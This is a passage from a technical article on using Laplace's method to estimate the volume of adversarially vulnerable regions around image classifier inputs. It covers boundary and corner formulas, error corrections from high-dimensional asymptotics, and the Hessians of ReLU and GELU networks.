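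In one dimension, the surface of Δ is an endpoint of an interval. *Facets of spherical random polytopes* (2019) gives formulas for a maximum inside the interval and for one at an endpoint. The integral of exp(βℓ) is about exp(βℓ*) √(2π/(βk)) around an interior maximum with curvature k, and about exp(βℓ*)/(βg) at an endpoint towards which the loss rises with slope g. For β = 100 and k = g = 1, the multipliers of exp(βℓ*) are 0.25 and 0.01. The endpoint contributes less because the loss starts falling immediately away from it, whereas the loss is flat at the top of a smooth peak.

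In higher dimensions, the surface acts as an endpoint only in the inward direction. In *Multivariate Laplace approximation with estimated error and application to limit theorems*, Kolokoltsov and Lapinski (2015) prove a formula for a flat boundary, with the endpoint factor for the inward direction and the Gaussian factor for the d − 1 directions along the boundary. They remark that a local change of coordinates turns a smooth curved boundary into a flat one. For a ball, this change adds a term for the curvature of the sphere.

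At δ* the gradient points straight outwards, because with any sideways component the loss could be increased by sliding along the surface. Call its length g. Now move sideways by a displacement s, which has d − 1 components. The sphere bends away from its tangent plane, so staying on it requires dropping inwards by about |s|²/(2ε), and this lowers the loss by g|s|²/(2ε). The sideways movement also changes the loss by ½ sᵀTs, where T is the tangential Hessian, the part of the Hessian of ℓ that involves only the sideways directions. Going a further distance t inwards from the sphere lowers the loss by about gt. Together these give

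loss ≈ ℓ* − gt − ½ sᵀAs, with A = (g/ε)I − T.

The integral over t from 0 to infinity is 1/(βg), and the integral over s is a Gaussian one in d − 1 dimensions. Before division by vol(Δ), the result is

exp(βℓ*) · (1/(βg)) · (2π/β)^((d−1)/2) · det(A)^(−1/2).

The second derivative in the inward direction does not appear in the formula. Typical values of t are around 1/(βg), so a term in t² contributes only about 1/β to the exponent. The tangential terms involve displacements of order 1/√β, so their contribution does not shrink as β grows. Kolokoltsov and Lapinski prove a matching result for points drawn from the tilted distribution: as β grows, their distance from a flat boundary follows an exponential distribution and their position along it a normal one. With β = 100, g = 1, ε = 1 and T = 0, the tilted distribution on a ball would form a thin patch on the surface, extending about 0.01 inwards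 and 0.1 in each sideways direction.

The matrix A has to be positive definite, so the loss may curve upwards along the ball's surface, but only at a rate below g/ε in every direction. This condition is easier to satisfy on a smaller ball, because its surface bends more sharply. A loss whose second derivatives are all zero still has a proper peak on the ball, because the sphere itself is curved.

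The volume of the failing region follows by the same reasoning as for the ellipsoid. The points with gt + ½ sᵀAs ≤ h form a cap shaped like a bowl, bounded by a paraboloid. At a distance t from the sphere its cross-section is an ellipsoid of depth h − gt in d − 1 dimensions, and adding up the cross-sections gives the volume

(2π)^((d−1)/2) h^((d+1)/2) / (g Γ((d+3)/2) det(A)^(1/2)).

The exponent of the depth is now (d + 1)/2 instead of d/2, so the matching β is (d + 1)/(2h) and the Chernoff bound is too high by a factor of about √(π(d + 1)).

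Tangential curvature noticeably changes p even on a disc of radius 1. When g = 1 and h = 0.02, a linear loss gives A = 1 and p of about 0.17%. If the loss curves upwards along the edge with a second derivative of 0.5, A falls to 0.5 and p rises to 0.24%. With a second derivative of −1, A is 2 and p is 0.12%. An attack that reports only δ*, ℓ* and the gradient doesn't provide enough information to distinguish these cases.

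### Checking the surface formula on a linear loss

For a linear loss T is zero, so A = (g/ε)I and the determinant of A is (g/ε)^(d−1). The integral becomes

exp(βℓ*) (2π)^((d−1)/2) ε^((d−1)/2) / (βg)^((d+1)/2).

Peterson (2024) derives this result differently in *A degenerate version of Brion's formula*, for any smooth, strictly convex body in place of the ball. When the exponent is linear, Stokes' theorem turns the volume integral into a surface integral divided by the slope. The exponent's highest point on the surface is an ordinary interior maximum in d − 1 dimensions, so the usual Laplace formula applies. The result depends on the body's shape through the Gaussian curvature at that point, which is the product of the d − 1 principal curvatures. For a sphere of radius ε, this curvature is ε^(−(d−1)), and substituting it into Peterson's formula gives the expression above.

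In three dimensions the exact integral is simple enough to compare. On a ball of radius 1 with slope 1, slicing the ball perpendicular to the gradient gives

2πe^β (β − 1)/β³,

apart from a term that is negligible for large β. The surface formula gives 2πe^β/β², so it is too high by 11% at β = 10 and by 1% at β = 100. The volume formula does similarly well. A cap of height h has the exact volume πh²(1 − h/3), and the paraboloid has the volume πh². For h = 0.1, these are 0.725% and 0.75% of the ball.

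In 3,072 dimensions, the same small mismatch between a sphere and a paraboloid can ruin the estimate. In the earlier example, a flat decision boundary a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge cut off a cap containing 1 part in 73 million of the ball's volume. If the ball has radius 1 and the loss has slope 1, the cap's depth is h = 0.9. The formula replaces this cap with a paraboloid that has about 10^390 times the volume of the whole ball. At the decision boundary, the cap's squared radius is 2h − h² = 0.99, while the paraboloid's is 2h = 1.8, and the volume depends on roughly the 1,536th power of the squared radius. For a linear loss on this ball, the formula for Z(β) is accurate only when β is well above d²/8, or about 1.2 million.

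The endpoint formula also fails when the outward slope g is nearly zero, because its factor 1/(βg) grows without limit. If the loss also curves downwards in the inward direction at a rate k, the true factor can't exceed half the Gaussian integral, ½√(2π/(βk)). At β = 100, k = 1 and g = 0.08, the endpoint formula gives 0.125, but the correct value is 0.073. At leading order, a maximum exactly on the surface with zero slope contributes half of what the interior formula gives, since only half of the peak lies inside the neighbourhood.

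### A worst perturbation at the corner of a cube

Many attacks limit the change to each input value separately, so that Δ is a cube with sides of length 2ε. For a linear loss in which every input has a nonzero slope, δ* is then a corner. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to input i at that corner, and let uᵢ be the distance by which input i retreats from its limit. Near the corner,

loss ≈ ℓ* − |g₁|u₁ − … − |g_d|u_d,

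and the integral of exp(βℓ) is a product of d endpoint integrals:

exp(βℓ*) × 1/(β|g₁|) × … × 1/(β|g_d|).

Dividing by (2ε)^d gives Z(β). The Hessian does not appear at leading order because each uᵢ is typically of order 1/β, so the quadratic terms in the exponent shrink like 1/β. This formula therefore needs only the gradient at δ*, whereas the interior and surface formulas need the determinant of a matrix with more than nine million entries for a 3,072-value photograph. If the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values shorten some sides of Δ, only the volume of Δ changes.

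For a linear loss there is an exact result to compare with. Gravin, Lasserre and colleagues (2011) set out the proof of a known formula in *The inverse moment problem for convex polytopes*. It expresses the integral of an exponential of a linear function over a simple polytope, a flat-sided body with exactly d edges at each corner, as a sum of one term per corner. A cube has 2^d corners, and the term for the highest one is the product above. The others have alternating signs and are smaller by a factor exp(−2εβ|gᵢ|) for every input that sits at its opposite limit. Added together, they turn each factor 1/(β|gᵢ|) into

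(1 − exp(−2εβ|gᵢ|)) / (β|gᵢ|).

The corner formula is therefore accurate when 2εβ|gᵢ| is large for every input. Suppose a linear loss on a 3,072-value photograph has equal slopes and rises by 3 from the centre to the corner. The corner formula then comes within roughly 10% of the exact integral only when β reaches about 5,300. Real slopes are unequal, and an input that barely affects the loss can make the required β much higher.

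A slope of exactly zero makes the corner formula infinite. If the loss is linear, the points where it is highest then fill an edge or a larger face of the cube, and Peterson's formula for polytopes includes the volume of that face. On a cube, each input with zero slope therefore contributes a factor of 2ε, the cube's full width.

With a curved loss, the worst perturbation can have some inputs at their limits and others in between. If r inputs are at their limits and the loss has a nonzero slope gᵢ in each, each contributes a factor of 1/(β|gᵢ|). The other d−r inputs together contribute the interior factor (2π/β)^((d−r)/2) det(H_free)^(−1/2), where H_free is H restricted to the rows and columns for those d−r inputs. This case is likely to matter in practice because an attack on a real network need not finish with all 3,072 values at their limits.

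The failing region at a corner is a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle or a tetrahedron, with one leg of length h/|gᵢ| along each edge of the cube. Its volume is

h^d / (d! |g₁| × … × |g_d|).

On a square with ε = 1, slopes of 1 and 2 and a depth of 0.4, the legs are 0.4 and 0.2 and the triangle has an area of 0.04. The square has an area of 4, so p is 1%.

*A laplace duality for integration* (2025) gives a general relation between an integral over a simplex and an exponential integral. When a function is integrated over a simplex with legs of length y, the Laplace transform of the result with respect to y is the function's multivariate Laplace transform divided by the transform variable λ. For the constant function 1, the multivariate transform is 1/λ^d, so the simplex's volume has the transform 1/λ^(d+1). Inverting this transform gives y^d/d!, which is the simplex volume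 above before the slopes rescale the legs.

Since the depth has the exponent d at a corner, the matching β is d/h, twice the interior value. The Chernoff bound then overestimates by a factor of about √(2πd), which is 139 for a photograph with 3,072 values. In the example on the square, the matching β is 5 and the bound is 3.7% rather than 1%.

For a linear loss, the simplex gives the exact fraction as long as none of its legs is longer than 2ε, which means that moving any single input from its worst limit to the opposite limit must lower the loss by at least h. With equal slopes and a rise of 3 from centre to corner, one such move lowers the loss by 0.002, so the fraction is exact only for h up to 0.002. At greater depths, the simplex extends outside the cube, and its volume is an upper bound on the volume of failures.

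## When is the approximation accurate, and how large is the remainder?

Laplace's formula replaces the loss near δ* with a quadratic and ignores the rest of the perturbation set. The error depends on the shape of the loss, on β and on the number of dimensions d. Let f(u) = ℓ* − ℓ(δ* + u) be the gap between the peak loss and the loss at displacement u from δ*. Then f(0) = 0, the Hessian of f at 0 is H, and the formula approximates the integral of exp(−βf). δ* lies strictly inside Δ unless stated otherwise.

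### Four conditions

The formula needs a single highest point. If the loss has two identical peaks, applying the formula to one of them gives half the right answer. If the highest points form a ridge, the loss doesn't curve along it, so H has a zero eigenvalue and the formula gives infinity.

The loss also has to be smooth around δ*. A loss with a sharp peak, such as f(u) = |u|, has no second derivative there, so the formula cannot be applied. With two continuous derivatives, the formula becomes exact as β grows, but how quickly the error shrinks depends on the higher derivatives. With four continuous derivatives, the relative error shrinks like 1/β. If the third derivative jumps at the peak, as it does for f(u) = ½u² + |u|³/6, the error shrinks only like 1/√β. For this f, the formula is 2.5% too high at β = 100. Replacing |u|³ with u³ would reduce the error from the area around the peak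 to about 0.2%.

H must be positive definite. A negative eigenvalue means the attack has stopped at a saddle point, from which the loss can still rise.

Finally, the Gaussian that replaces the peak has to fit inside Δ. Its covariance matrix is (βH)^(−1), so its standard deviation along the i-th eigenvector is 1/√(βkᵢ). At the matching value β = d/(2h), this equals aᵢ/√d, where aᵢ is the semi-axis of the failure ellipsoid. The previous section asked for the whole ellipsoid to lie inside the ball, but in high dimensions that is stricter than necessary. Nearly all displacements u drawn from the Gaussian are almost perpendicular to δ*, so the squared distance from the ball's centre is close to |δ*|² + |u|². If no few directions dominate the sum of the aᵢ², |u|² is in turn close to their average. The Gaussian therefore fits if

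|δ*|² + (average of the aᵢ²) < ε²,

with a little room to spare. Suppose that d = 3,072, δ* is halfway to the edge and every semi-axis is 0.8ε. The ellipsoid sticks out as far as 1.3ε from the centre, but the sum is only 0.89ε² and almost none of the ellipsoid's volume is outside the ball. Even a single semi-axis of 5ε does little harm, because points spread evenly over the ellipsoid have a standard deviation of only 0.09ε in that direction.

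### A local error and a tail error

Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, splits the error at a boundary around the peak. Inside the boundary, the error comes from the third and higher derivatives of the loss. Outside it, the error comes from the Gaussian's tail, which the formula wrongly includes, and the true integrand's tail, which the formula omits.

The boundary is the ellipsoid √(uᵀHu) = R√(d/β). At the matching β, R = 1 gives the failure ellipsoid, and a larger R stretches it by a factor of R. Increasing R makes both tails smaller but requires the derivatives to behave well over a larger region. The Gaussian's tail contributes at most a multiple of exp(−(R − 1)²d/4), which is negligible in thousands of dimensions.

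The tail of the true integrand is harder to control, because derivatives at δ* contain no information about distant parts of Δ. Katsevich assumes that f grows at least in proportion to distance, roughly

f(u) ≥ a √(d/β) √(uᵀHu)

for some positive constant a. Her theorem also requires R to be at least 4, and larger if a is small. For convex f, where she uses a = ¼, R has to be about 38. With these values, f is at least 8h everywhere outside the boundary, so there can't be a second failing region.

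When applied to a perturbation set Δ, the theorem also requires the stretched ellipsoid to fit inside Δ, because the integrand drops to zero at the edge and isn't smooth there. If an ellipsoid four times as large as the failure ellipsoid in every direction fits, the failure ellipsoid occupies at most 4^(−d) of Δ. For a 3,072-value photograph, the theorem therefore only covers vulnerable fractions below about 10^(−1850). The test with the aᵢ suggests that the formula can still be accurate for larger fractions, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

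### The first correction

When the conditions hold and d is fixed, the true integral equals the Laplace value times 1 + c₁/β, plus terms that shrink like 1/β² or faster. In one dimension,

c₁ = 5f₃²/(24f₂³) − f₄/(8f₂²),

where f₂, f₃ and f₄ are the second, third and fourth derivatives of f at the peak. The third derivative enters as a square because a cubic term raises the loss on one side of the peak and lowers it by the same amount on the other. To first order the two effects cancel, but exponentiating turns equal gains and losses into a net gain. A positive f₄ makes the loss fall faster than the quadratic on both sides, so it reduces the integral.

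The function f(t) = t − 1 − log t, which has its minimum at t = 1, is a good test because the integral of e^(−βf(t)) over t > 0 can be written exactly using the gamma function. The derivatives at the minimum are f₂ = 1, f₃ = −2 and f₄ = 6, so c₁ = 5/6 − 3/4 = 1/12. At β = 1, the Laplace formula gives 2.507 and the exact integral is 2.718. Multiplying the Laplace estimate by 1 + 1/12 gives 2.716, which reduces the error from 8% to 0.1%.

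In d dimensions, Katsevich first changes coordinates so that H becomes the identity matrix. In these coordinates,

c₁ = (1/12) Σ fᵢⱼₖ² + (1/8) Σᵢ (Σⱼ fᵢⱼⱼ)² − (1/8) Σ fᵢᵢⱼⱼ,

where each subscript stands for a derivative and the first and last sums run over every combination of indices. For d = 1, this reduces to the one-dimensional formula.

With 3,072 dimensions there are about 29 billion third derivatives in the first sum. An equivalent formula in the same paper avoids them:

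c₁ = (1/72) E[D₃²] − (1/24) E[D₄].

Here E denotes an average over random displacements u from a Gaussian with covariance H^(−1), and D₃ and D₄ are the third and fourth derivatives of f(su) with respect to s at s = 0. Each draw only requires derivatives of the loss along one straight line through δ*. One could therefore estimate c₁ from a modest number of lines, provided H is available to generate the draws and D₃² and D₄ don't vary too much between them. This is probably the most practical check on a Laplace estimate, since a large c₁/β means the uncorrected formula is unreliable.

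### An error at a point and an error in an integral

The quadratic approximation can have a much larger error at a given point than in the integral. In the gamma-function example with β = 100, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, and at that distance from the peak the cubic term changes the exponent by about 0.03. The integral is off by only 0.08%, because the cubic errors on the two sides of the peak mostly cancel.

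In high dimensions the confusion can hide a large error. Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, use a Laplace approximation to protect photographs and artworks from misuse by image generators. They add a faint perturbation to a picture so that a generator fine-tuned on it produces poor images whatever the prompt. This requires a probability distribution over likely prompts, each represented by 59,136 numbers. They use a Gaussian centred on the most likely prompt c_x with covariance H^(−1). They give the error as O(|c − c_x|³), where c is another prompt, and call it negligible because the sampled prompts are close to c_x.

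That expression is the remainder of a Taylor series at one point, and it is small only near c_x. A typical draw from a 59,136-dimensional Gaussian is about √59,136, or 243, standard deviations from the centre. If q is the third derivative of the log-probability in the direction of the draw, with distance measured in standard deviations, the cubic term is 243³q/6, or about 2.4 million times q. This is below 1 only if q is less than about 4 × 10^(−7), and the paper establishes no comparable bound. The paper does acknowledge that the approximation can have significant errors if the true distribution has several peaks or heavy tails.

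Wan and colleagues also replace H^(−1) with a multiple of the identity matrix. Assuming that H is diagonal, they calculate that the cosine dissimilarity between the diagonals of H^(−1) and its replacement is at most 0.0909 in their standard settings (0 would mean they are proportional). A small dissimilarity does not guarantee an accurate volume estimate. Suppose half of the diagonal entries of H^(−1) are 1.458 and the other half are 0.542, and the approximation sets them all to 1. The dissimilarity is then 0.091, but the approximate Gaussian integral is too large by a factor of about 10^1513.

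The protection may still work despite this, because it needs only a reasonable variety of prompts, and the paper tests it directly on faces and paintings. Estimating a vulnerable fraction requires a more accurate approximation, because the integral itself is the result.

### Two losses with the same cross-sections

Consider two ways of adding a fourth-order term to the same quadratic peak:

- separable: f(u) = ½|u|² + (a/24)(u₁⁴ + … + u_d⁴)
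- radial: f(u) = ½|u|² + (a/24)|u|⁴

Along any coordinate axis, both equal ½t² + (a/24)t⁴. They have the same H, and inspecting them one input at a time would reveal no difference. But their first corrections are

c₁ = −ad/8 for the separable loss and c₁ = −ad(d + 2)/24 for the radial loss.

Averaging over random lines explains the gap, because a typical displacement spreads its length over all d coordinates. Each uᵢ is about 1 in size, so the sum of the uᵢ⁴ is about 3d, while the fourth power of the length is about d².

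For d = 3,072, a = 1 and a depth of h = 0.1, the matching β is 15,360. For the separable loss, c₁/β is −0.025, so the Laplace formula is about 2.5% too high. For the radial loss, c₁/β is −25.6. Applying this correction would make the integral −24.6 times the Laplace value, which is impossible because the integrand is positive.

Both Katsevich and Katsevich and Katsevich study the radial example with a = 1. The 2024 paper gives every coefficient of the ordinary expansion, in which the corrections are added to 1. The 2026 paper expands the logarithm of the integral instead. For the radial loss above, the two approaches give these values for the true integral divided by the Laplace value:

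| Approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Laplace formula alone | 1 |
| First correction added | −24.6 |
| First two corrections added | 304 |
| First correction to the logarithm | 7.5 × 10^(−12) |
| First two corrections to the logarithm | 1.8 × 10^(−11) |
| Exact | 1.7 × 10^(−11) |

The ordinary expansion becomes less accurate with each added term, while two corrections to the logarithm reduce the error to about 5%. When the two expansions differ this much, exp(c₁/β) is a much better correction factor than 1 + c₁/β, and it uses the same derivatives.

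The ellipsoid estimate of p has a similar error. The radial loss falls 0.1 below its peak at a distance of 0.4436, while the quadratic approximation does so at 0.4472. This 0.8% difference makes the ellipsoid's volume about 70 billion times too large. If Δ is a ball of radius 1 that contains the peak, the estimate is about 10^(−1074) and the true fraction is about 10^(−1084). The logarithm of the estimate is therefore within 1% of the true logarithm, which might be accurate enough to compare two networks whose fractions differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

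### Ordinary sources of a radial term

A radial loss already arose in the previous section, in the example of a linear loss on a ball of radius 1. The formula for a peak on the surface replaces the sphere with a paraboloid. At a sideways distance s from the peak, the sphere has dropped by 1 − √(1 − s²), or about ½s² + s⁴/8. The s⁴/8 term is radial, with a = 3. To leading order it gives c₁ = −d²/8, which is why that formula was accurate only for β well above d²/8.

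Cross-entropy also creates a radial term, even if the network's margin is perfectly quadratic. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^m). Suppose that the margin is m = m* − ½uᵀKu for a positive definite matrix K. In coordinates where the loss has unit curvature, its fourth-order part is then exactly the radial term with

a = −3e^(−m*).

The negative sign means the loss falls more slowly than its quadratic approximation, so the ellipsoid is too small. For m* = 3 and the misclassification threshold τ = log 2, the squared semi-axes are 82% of their true values. This lowers p by 18% in two dimensions and by a factor of about 10^129 in 3,072 dimensions.

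Using the margin instead of cross-entropy avoids this error without changing which perturbations count as failures. In this example, applying the ellipsoid formula to the margin, with depth m* and curvature matrix K, gives the exact volume. More generally, any increasing function of the loss defines the same failing region if the same function is applied to the threshold, and the best one for a Laplace estimate makes the peak as close to quadratic as possible. A real network's margin has its own higher derivatives, so it would still be worth estimating c₁ after the change.

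### Guarantees when the dimension grows

Classical theorems on Laplace's method fix d and let β grow, so they don't establish how large β has to be for a given d. Katsevich covers the case where both grow. Besides the growth condition, she assumes that f has a single minimum with a positive definite H, and enough continuous derivatives inside the stretched ellipsoid (four for a bound on the first error). She measures the derivatives by their operator norms, the largest value along any unit direction, in coordinates where H is the identity. If the norms of the third and fourth derivatives don't grow with d, the relative error is at most a constant times d²/β. Earlier general results needed β to be much larger than d³.

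The radial example shows that the dependence on d² can't be improved without further assumptions, since its k-th correction grows like (d²/β)^k. The separable loss has the same operator norms but a much smaller error, so the theorem's bound overestimates its error. A similar gap appeared in logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Earlier researchers counted the terms in c₁ and concluded that the correction isn't small unless d³/β is. Katsevich proves that, for random Gaussian data, the correction is very likely to be at most a constant times d²/β.

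At the matching β = d/(2h), the ratio d²/β equals 2hd. For a photograph with 3,072 values and h = 0.1, this is about 614, far outside the range where the theorem guarantees a small error. If the third and fourth derivatives are of order 1, the depth h must be well below 1/(2d), or about 0.00016, for the guarantee to apply. Smaller derivatives would allow greater depths, which is another reason to measure c₁.

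Katsevich and Katsevich extend the range in which the approximation is accurate by bounding the error in the logarithm of the integral. A loss that splits into d identical one-dimensional parts shows why this helps. Its integral is a product of d factors, each close to 1 + c/β, where c is the one-dimensional correction, so the logarithm is about dc/β. Expanding the product itself gives a series in powers of dc/β, and the first few terms are accurate only when dc/β is small.

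The error bound assumes that the operator norms of the relevant derivatives stay below a constant independent of d, and that f grows at least roughly logarithmically far from the peak. For any L, a series with L − 1 corrections then gives the logarithm of the integral with an error of order d^(L+1)/β^L, apart from extra logarithmic factors when d is very small. The proof changes coordinates to make the peak more nearly quadratic. In one dimension, if f(x) = ½x² + (g/6)x³, substituting x = t − (g/6)t² removes the cubic term. The substitution also stretches some regions and shrinks others, which adds the logarithm of the volume change to the exponent as a smaller disturbance. Repeating the procedure leaves a quadratic exponent, whose integral has an exact formula, plus a remainder that the proof bounds.

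At the matching β, the error term becomes d(2h)^L. The series can work for d = 3,072 if 2h is well below 1, but it may need many corrections. With h = 0.1, the error term is 123 for L = 2 and about 0.04 for L = 7. L = 7 requires six corrections, which involve derivatives of the loss up to order 14. In the radial example, the error after one correction was far smaller than 123. The next term was only 0.85, because its coefficient is about 1/144.

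Neither theorem supplies an error bar for a particular network. Both bounds contain constants that the papers leave unspecified and that can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Even with known constants, calculating an error bar would require bounding the network's high-order derivatives over a whole region.

They call the requirement that d/β be small the concentration threshold. Above this threshold, the integral generally doesn't concentrate near the peak, so derivatives at the peak can't determine it. At the matching β, d/β equals 2h, so whether those derivatives can describe the failing region depends on the region's depth relative to the higher derivatives, not directly on d.

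Related theorems bound the total variation distance between the tilted distribution and the Gaussian, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. According to Katsevich and Katsevich, Spokoiny (2023) bounds this distance by a multiple of d^(3/2)/√β, and both Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2025) and Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025) improve this to d/√β. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick call their bounds computable in their paper's title, so theirs are the most promising for getting an actual number. However, for the photograph with h = 0.1, d/√β is about 25, while the distance can never exceed 1.

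The Laplace formula can be inaccurate even when the total variation distance is small. For the radial loss with d = 3,072 and β = 400,000, the distance is only about 0.02, but the formula overestimates the integral by a factor of 2.7. The fourth-order term lowers exp(−βf) by nearly the same factor at all typical displacements. Normalizing exp(−βf) into a probability distribution removes that common factor, so the Gaussian still produces very good samples. Someone who checks a Laplace approximation by comparing samples could therefore easily miss the error in the integral.

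### Missed maxima

Leaving out distant parts of Δ can only make the estimate too low. Since exp(βℓ) is positive everywhere, each additional peak increases Z(β), and each additional failing region increases p. If the estimate for every known peak is accurate and the ellipsoids don't overlap, the sum of these estimates is a lower bound on p, and it is too low if the attack has missed a peak. The local error can have either sign, so it may offset this underestimate. For example, a positive radial term makes the ellipsoid too large.

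The missing volume can be enormous, because in high dimensions the highest peak needn't have the largest failing region. Compare two quadratic peaks with the same curvature in every direction, k₁ and k₂, and with depths h₁ and h₂. The second region's volume divided by the first's is

(h₂k₁ / (h₁k₂))^(d/2).

If the second peak is 10% less deep but 20% less sharply curved, the second region is 1.125^(d/2) times as large as the first. That is 12.5% larger for d = 2, but more than 10^78 times as large for d = 3,072, where an estimate based on the worst perturbation alone would miss almost all of p.

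This is consistent with the highest peak dominating Z(β) for large β. At the matching β for the first peak, the lower, broader peak still contributes far more. The higher peak dominates only once β is about 2.2 times as large, and the integral then describes a smaller depth than the one of interest.

Attacks often run from several random starting points and report the highest loss they find. For a volume estimate, it would be better to keep every distinct maximum above the threshold and compare the values of (d/2) log h − ½ log det(H), which rank the regions by volume. The sum of their volumes can still be far too low if the search tends to find sharp peaks and miss broad ones. More starting points may reveal more of the missing volume but can't prove that none remains. Katsevich's growth condition would rule out other failing regions, but checking it requires a guaranteed bound on the loss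 throughout the rest of Δ.

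## What happens with ReLU networks and nearly singular Hessians?

Many image classifiers use ReLU units. Each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is linear on either side of z = 0 and has a kink there. The convolutions and fully connected layers between the units only add and multiply by constants, and so does batch normalization once training has ended. So as long as no unit switches on or off, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The kinks divide the input space into flat-sided pieces, with a different linear function on each.

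### No peaks inside a piece

On one piece, the class scores are Wᵀx + b, where each column of W is the gradient of one score. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy loss there:

W (diag(q) − qqᵀ) Wᵀ,

where q is the list of class probabilities. This matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, so in every direction the loss either curves upwards or is straight. In other words, the loss is convex on the piece. With two classes the Hessian is q(1 − q)ggᵀ, where q is now the probability of the wrong class and g is the gradient of the margin. The margin between two fixed classes is linear, so its own Hessian is zero.

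The loss is convex within each piece, so it can't have a strict maximum inside one. On any short segment centred on a point inside the piece, the average loss at the two ends is at least the loss at the centre, so at least one end has a loss as high as the centre's. The interior Laplace formula requires H, which is minus the Hessian, to have only positive eigenvalues, but H has no positive eigenvalues within a piece.

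Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, prove the same property and note that it does not make the loss convex across pieces. For example, two ReLU units can compute −|u| as −max(0, u) − max(0, −u). This function has its maximum at u = 0, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else.

The worst perturbation must therefore lie on the edge of Δ or at a kink, unless the loss is constant across a whole piece. If it is a strict maximum inside Δ, it must be a corner of every piece it touches, because no segment centred on it can stay within one piece. In 3,072 dimensions, a corner requires at least 3,072 units (or comparisons in a max-pooling layer) to be exactly at their switching points. Large networks have enough units for such corners to exist, but an attack with a small ε is more likely to end on the edge.

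If Δ is a ball and δ* is on its surface but not on a kink, the ReLU structure simplifies the surface formula. With two classes, the only curved direction is the gradient direction, which points straight outwards at δ*. The tangential Hessian T is zero, and A = (g/ε)I requires nothing but the length of the loss gradient. With ten classes, at most eight of the 3,071 sideways directions have any curvature. The matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ maps a list of equal numbers to zero, which limits the rank of the Hessian to nine, and the gradient uses up one of those nine directions. (Yao and colleagues give the looser limit of ten. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) makes the same reduction, from K classes to K − 1, for Hessians with respect to the weights.)

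This makes the determinant easy to calculate, but it may describe a region that is far too small. With g = 1, ε = 1 and h = 0.1, a typical failure under the surface formula lies about 0.45 sideways from δ*, almost half the ball's radius. The formula is valid only if the network stays close to the same linear function over that whole distance.

### Curvature that comes from kinks

A ReLU network can follow a curved peak closely even though its second derivatives are zero. Suppose the slope of the loss falls by 0.25 at a kink every 0.01 along a line. Over longer distances, the loss then follows 3 − ½·25u², the profile of the broad disc peak from earlier. The exact Hessian between two kinks is zero, but comparing gradients at points 0.1 apart gives a curvature of 25.

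Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use such comparisons for this reason. They approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector z by

(∇ℓ(x + sz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / s

with a finite step s, so that the result reflects the neighbourhood rather than a single piece. For a volume estimate, s should probably be comparable to the size of the failing region. One difficulty is that this expression is not exactly linear in z for a ReLU network. Different choices of z may not fit any single symmetric matrix, and the determinant then depends on how one averages them.

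### What smooth activations change

GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that resemble ReLU, and many newer networks use them. They allow the class scores themselves to curve. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write out the case of a network with one hidden layer and a single score f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(w₁x), where σ is the activation function. The Hessian of the score is

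w₁ᵀ diag(σ″(w₁x) ⊙ w₂) w₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of w₂ can have either sign, so the score can curve downwards in some directions and upwards in others. This makes a smooth interior maximum possible.

Even with a smooth activation such as GELU, the worst perturbation in a small ball usually lies on the surface, because the gradient is too large to vanish anywhere inside. The Hessian H can also remain nearly singular. GELU's second derivative is 0.80 at z = 0 but only about −0.002 at z = ±4, so units whose inputs are far from zero contribute almost nothing to H. In the one-layer formula, any direction perpendicular to the weights of all the units whose inputs are near zero therefore has almost no curvature.

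Singla, Singla and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. It was larger for activations with a higher maximum second derivative, as the formula suggests. However, a large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upwards in at least one direction, and at an interior peak it must curve downwards in all 3,072.

### Measured input spectra

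Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 Hessian eigenvalues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and averaged them over 100 test images. Only a few were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced those. On CIFAR-10, the gradient also tended to align with the most curved direction. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If the same were true at a worst perturbation on the surface of a ball, much of the curvature would be in the outward direction, which the surface formula leaves out.

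Yao and colleagues report the largest eigenvalue for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For one architecture trained with eight different batch sizes, it ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on training images and from 100 to 240 on test images. For another trained with four batch sizes, it ranged from 0.15 to 12 on training images and from 230 to 704 on test images.

Much of the gap between training and test images probably comes from the networks' confidence. They had trained until the loss was about 0.001, where the factor q(1 − q) in the curvature is also about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary. This factor also reduces the curvature at a very bad perturbation, where the network is confident in the wrong class. Singla, Wallace and colleagues prove the related result that the Hessian is close to rank one when there are many classes and one has nearly all the probability.

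The largest eigenvalue at a clean image was also a poor guide to robustness. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the network trained with batches of 512 had a smaller top eigenvalue on test images than the one trained with batches of 32 (100 against 235) and a smaller gradient. But under a one-step attack that moved each input value by 0.02, its accuracy was only 12.9%, compared with 31.2% for the other network. A volume estimate needs the spectrum at δ* itself, because spectra can differ between clean and perturbed images. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found eigenvalues about ten times as high, on average, at adversarial images.

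### Computing the determinant

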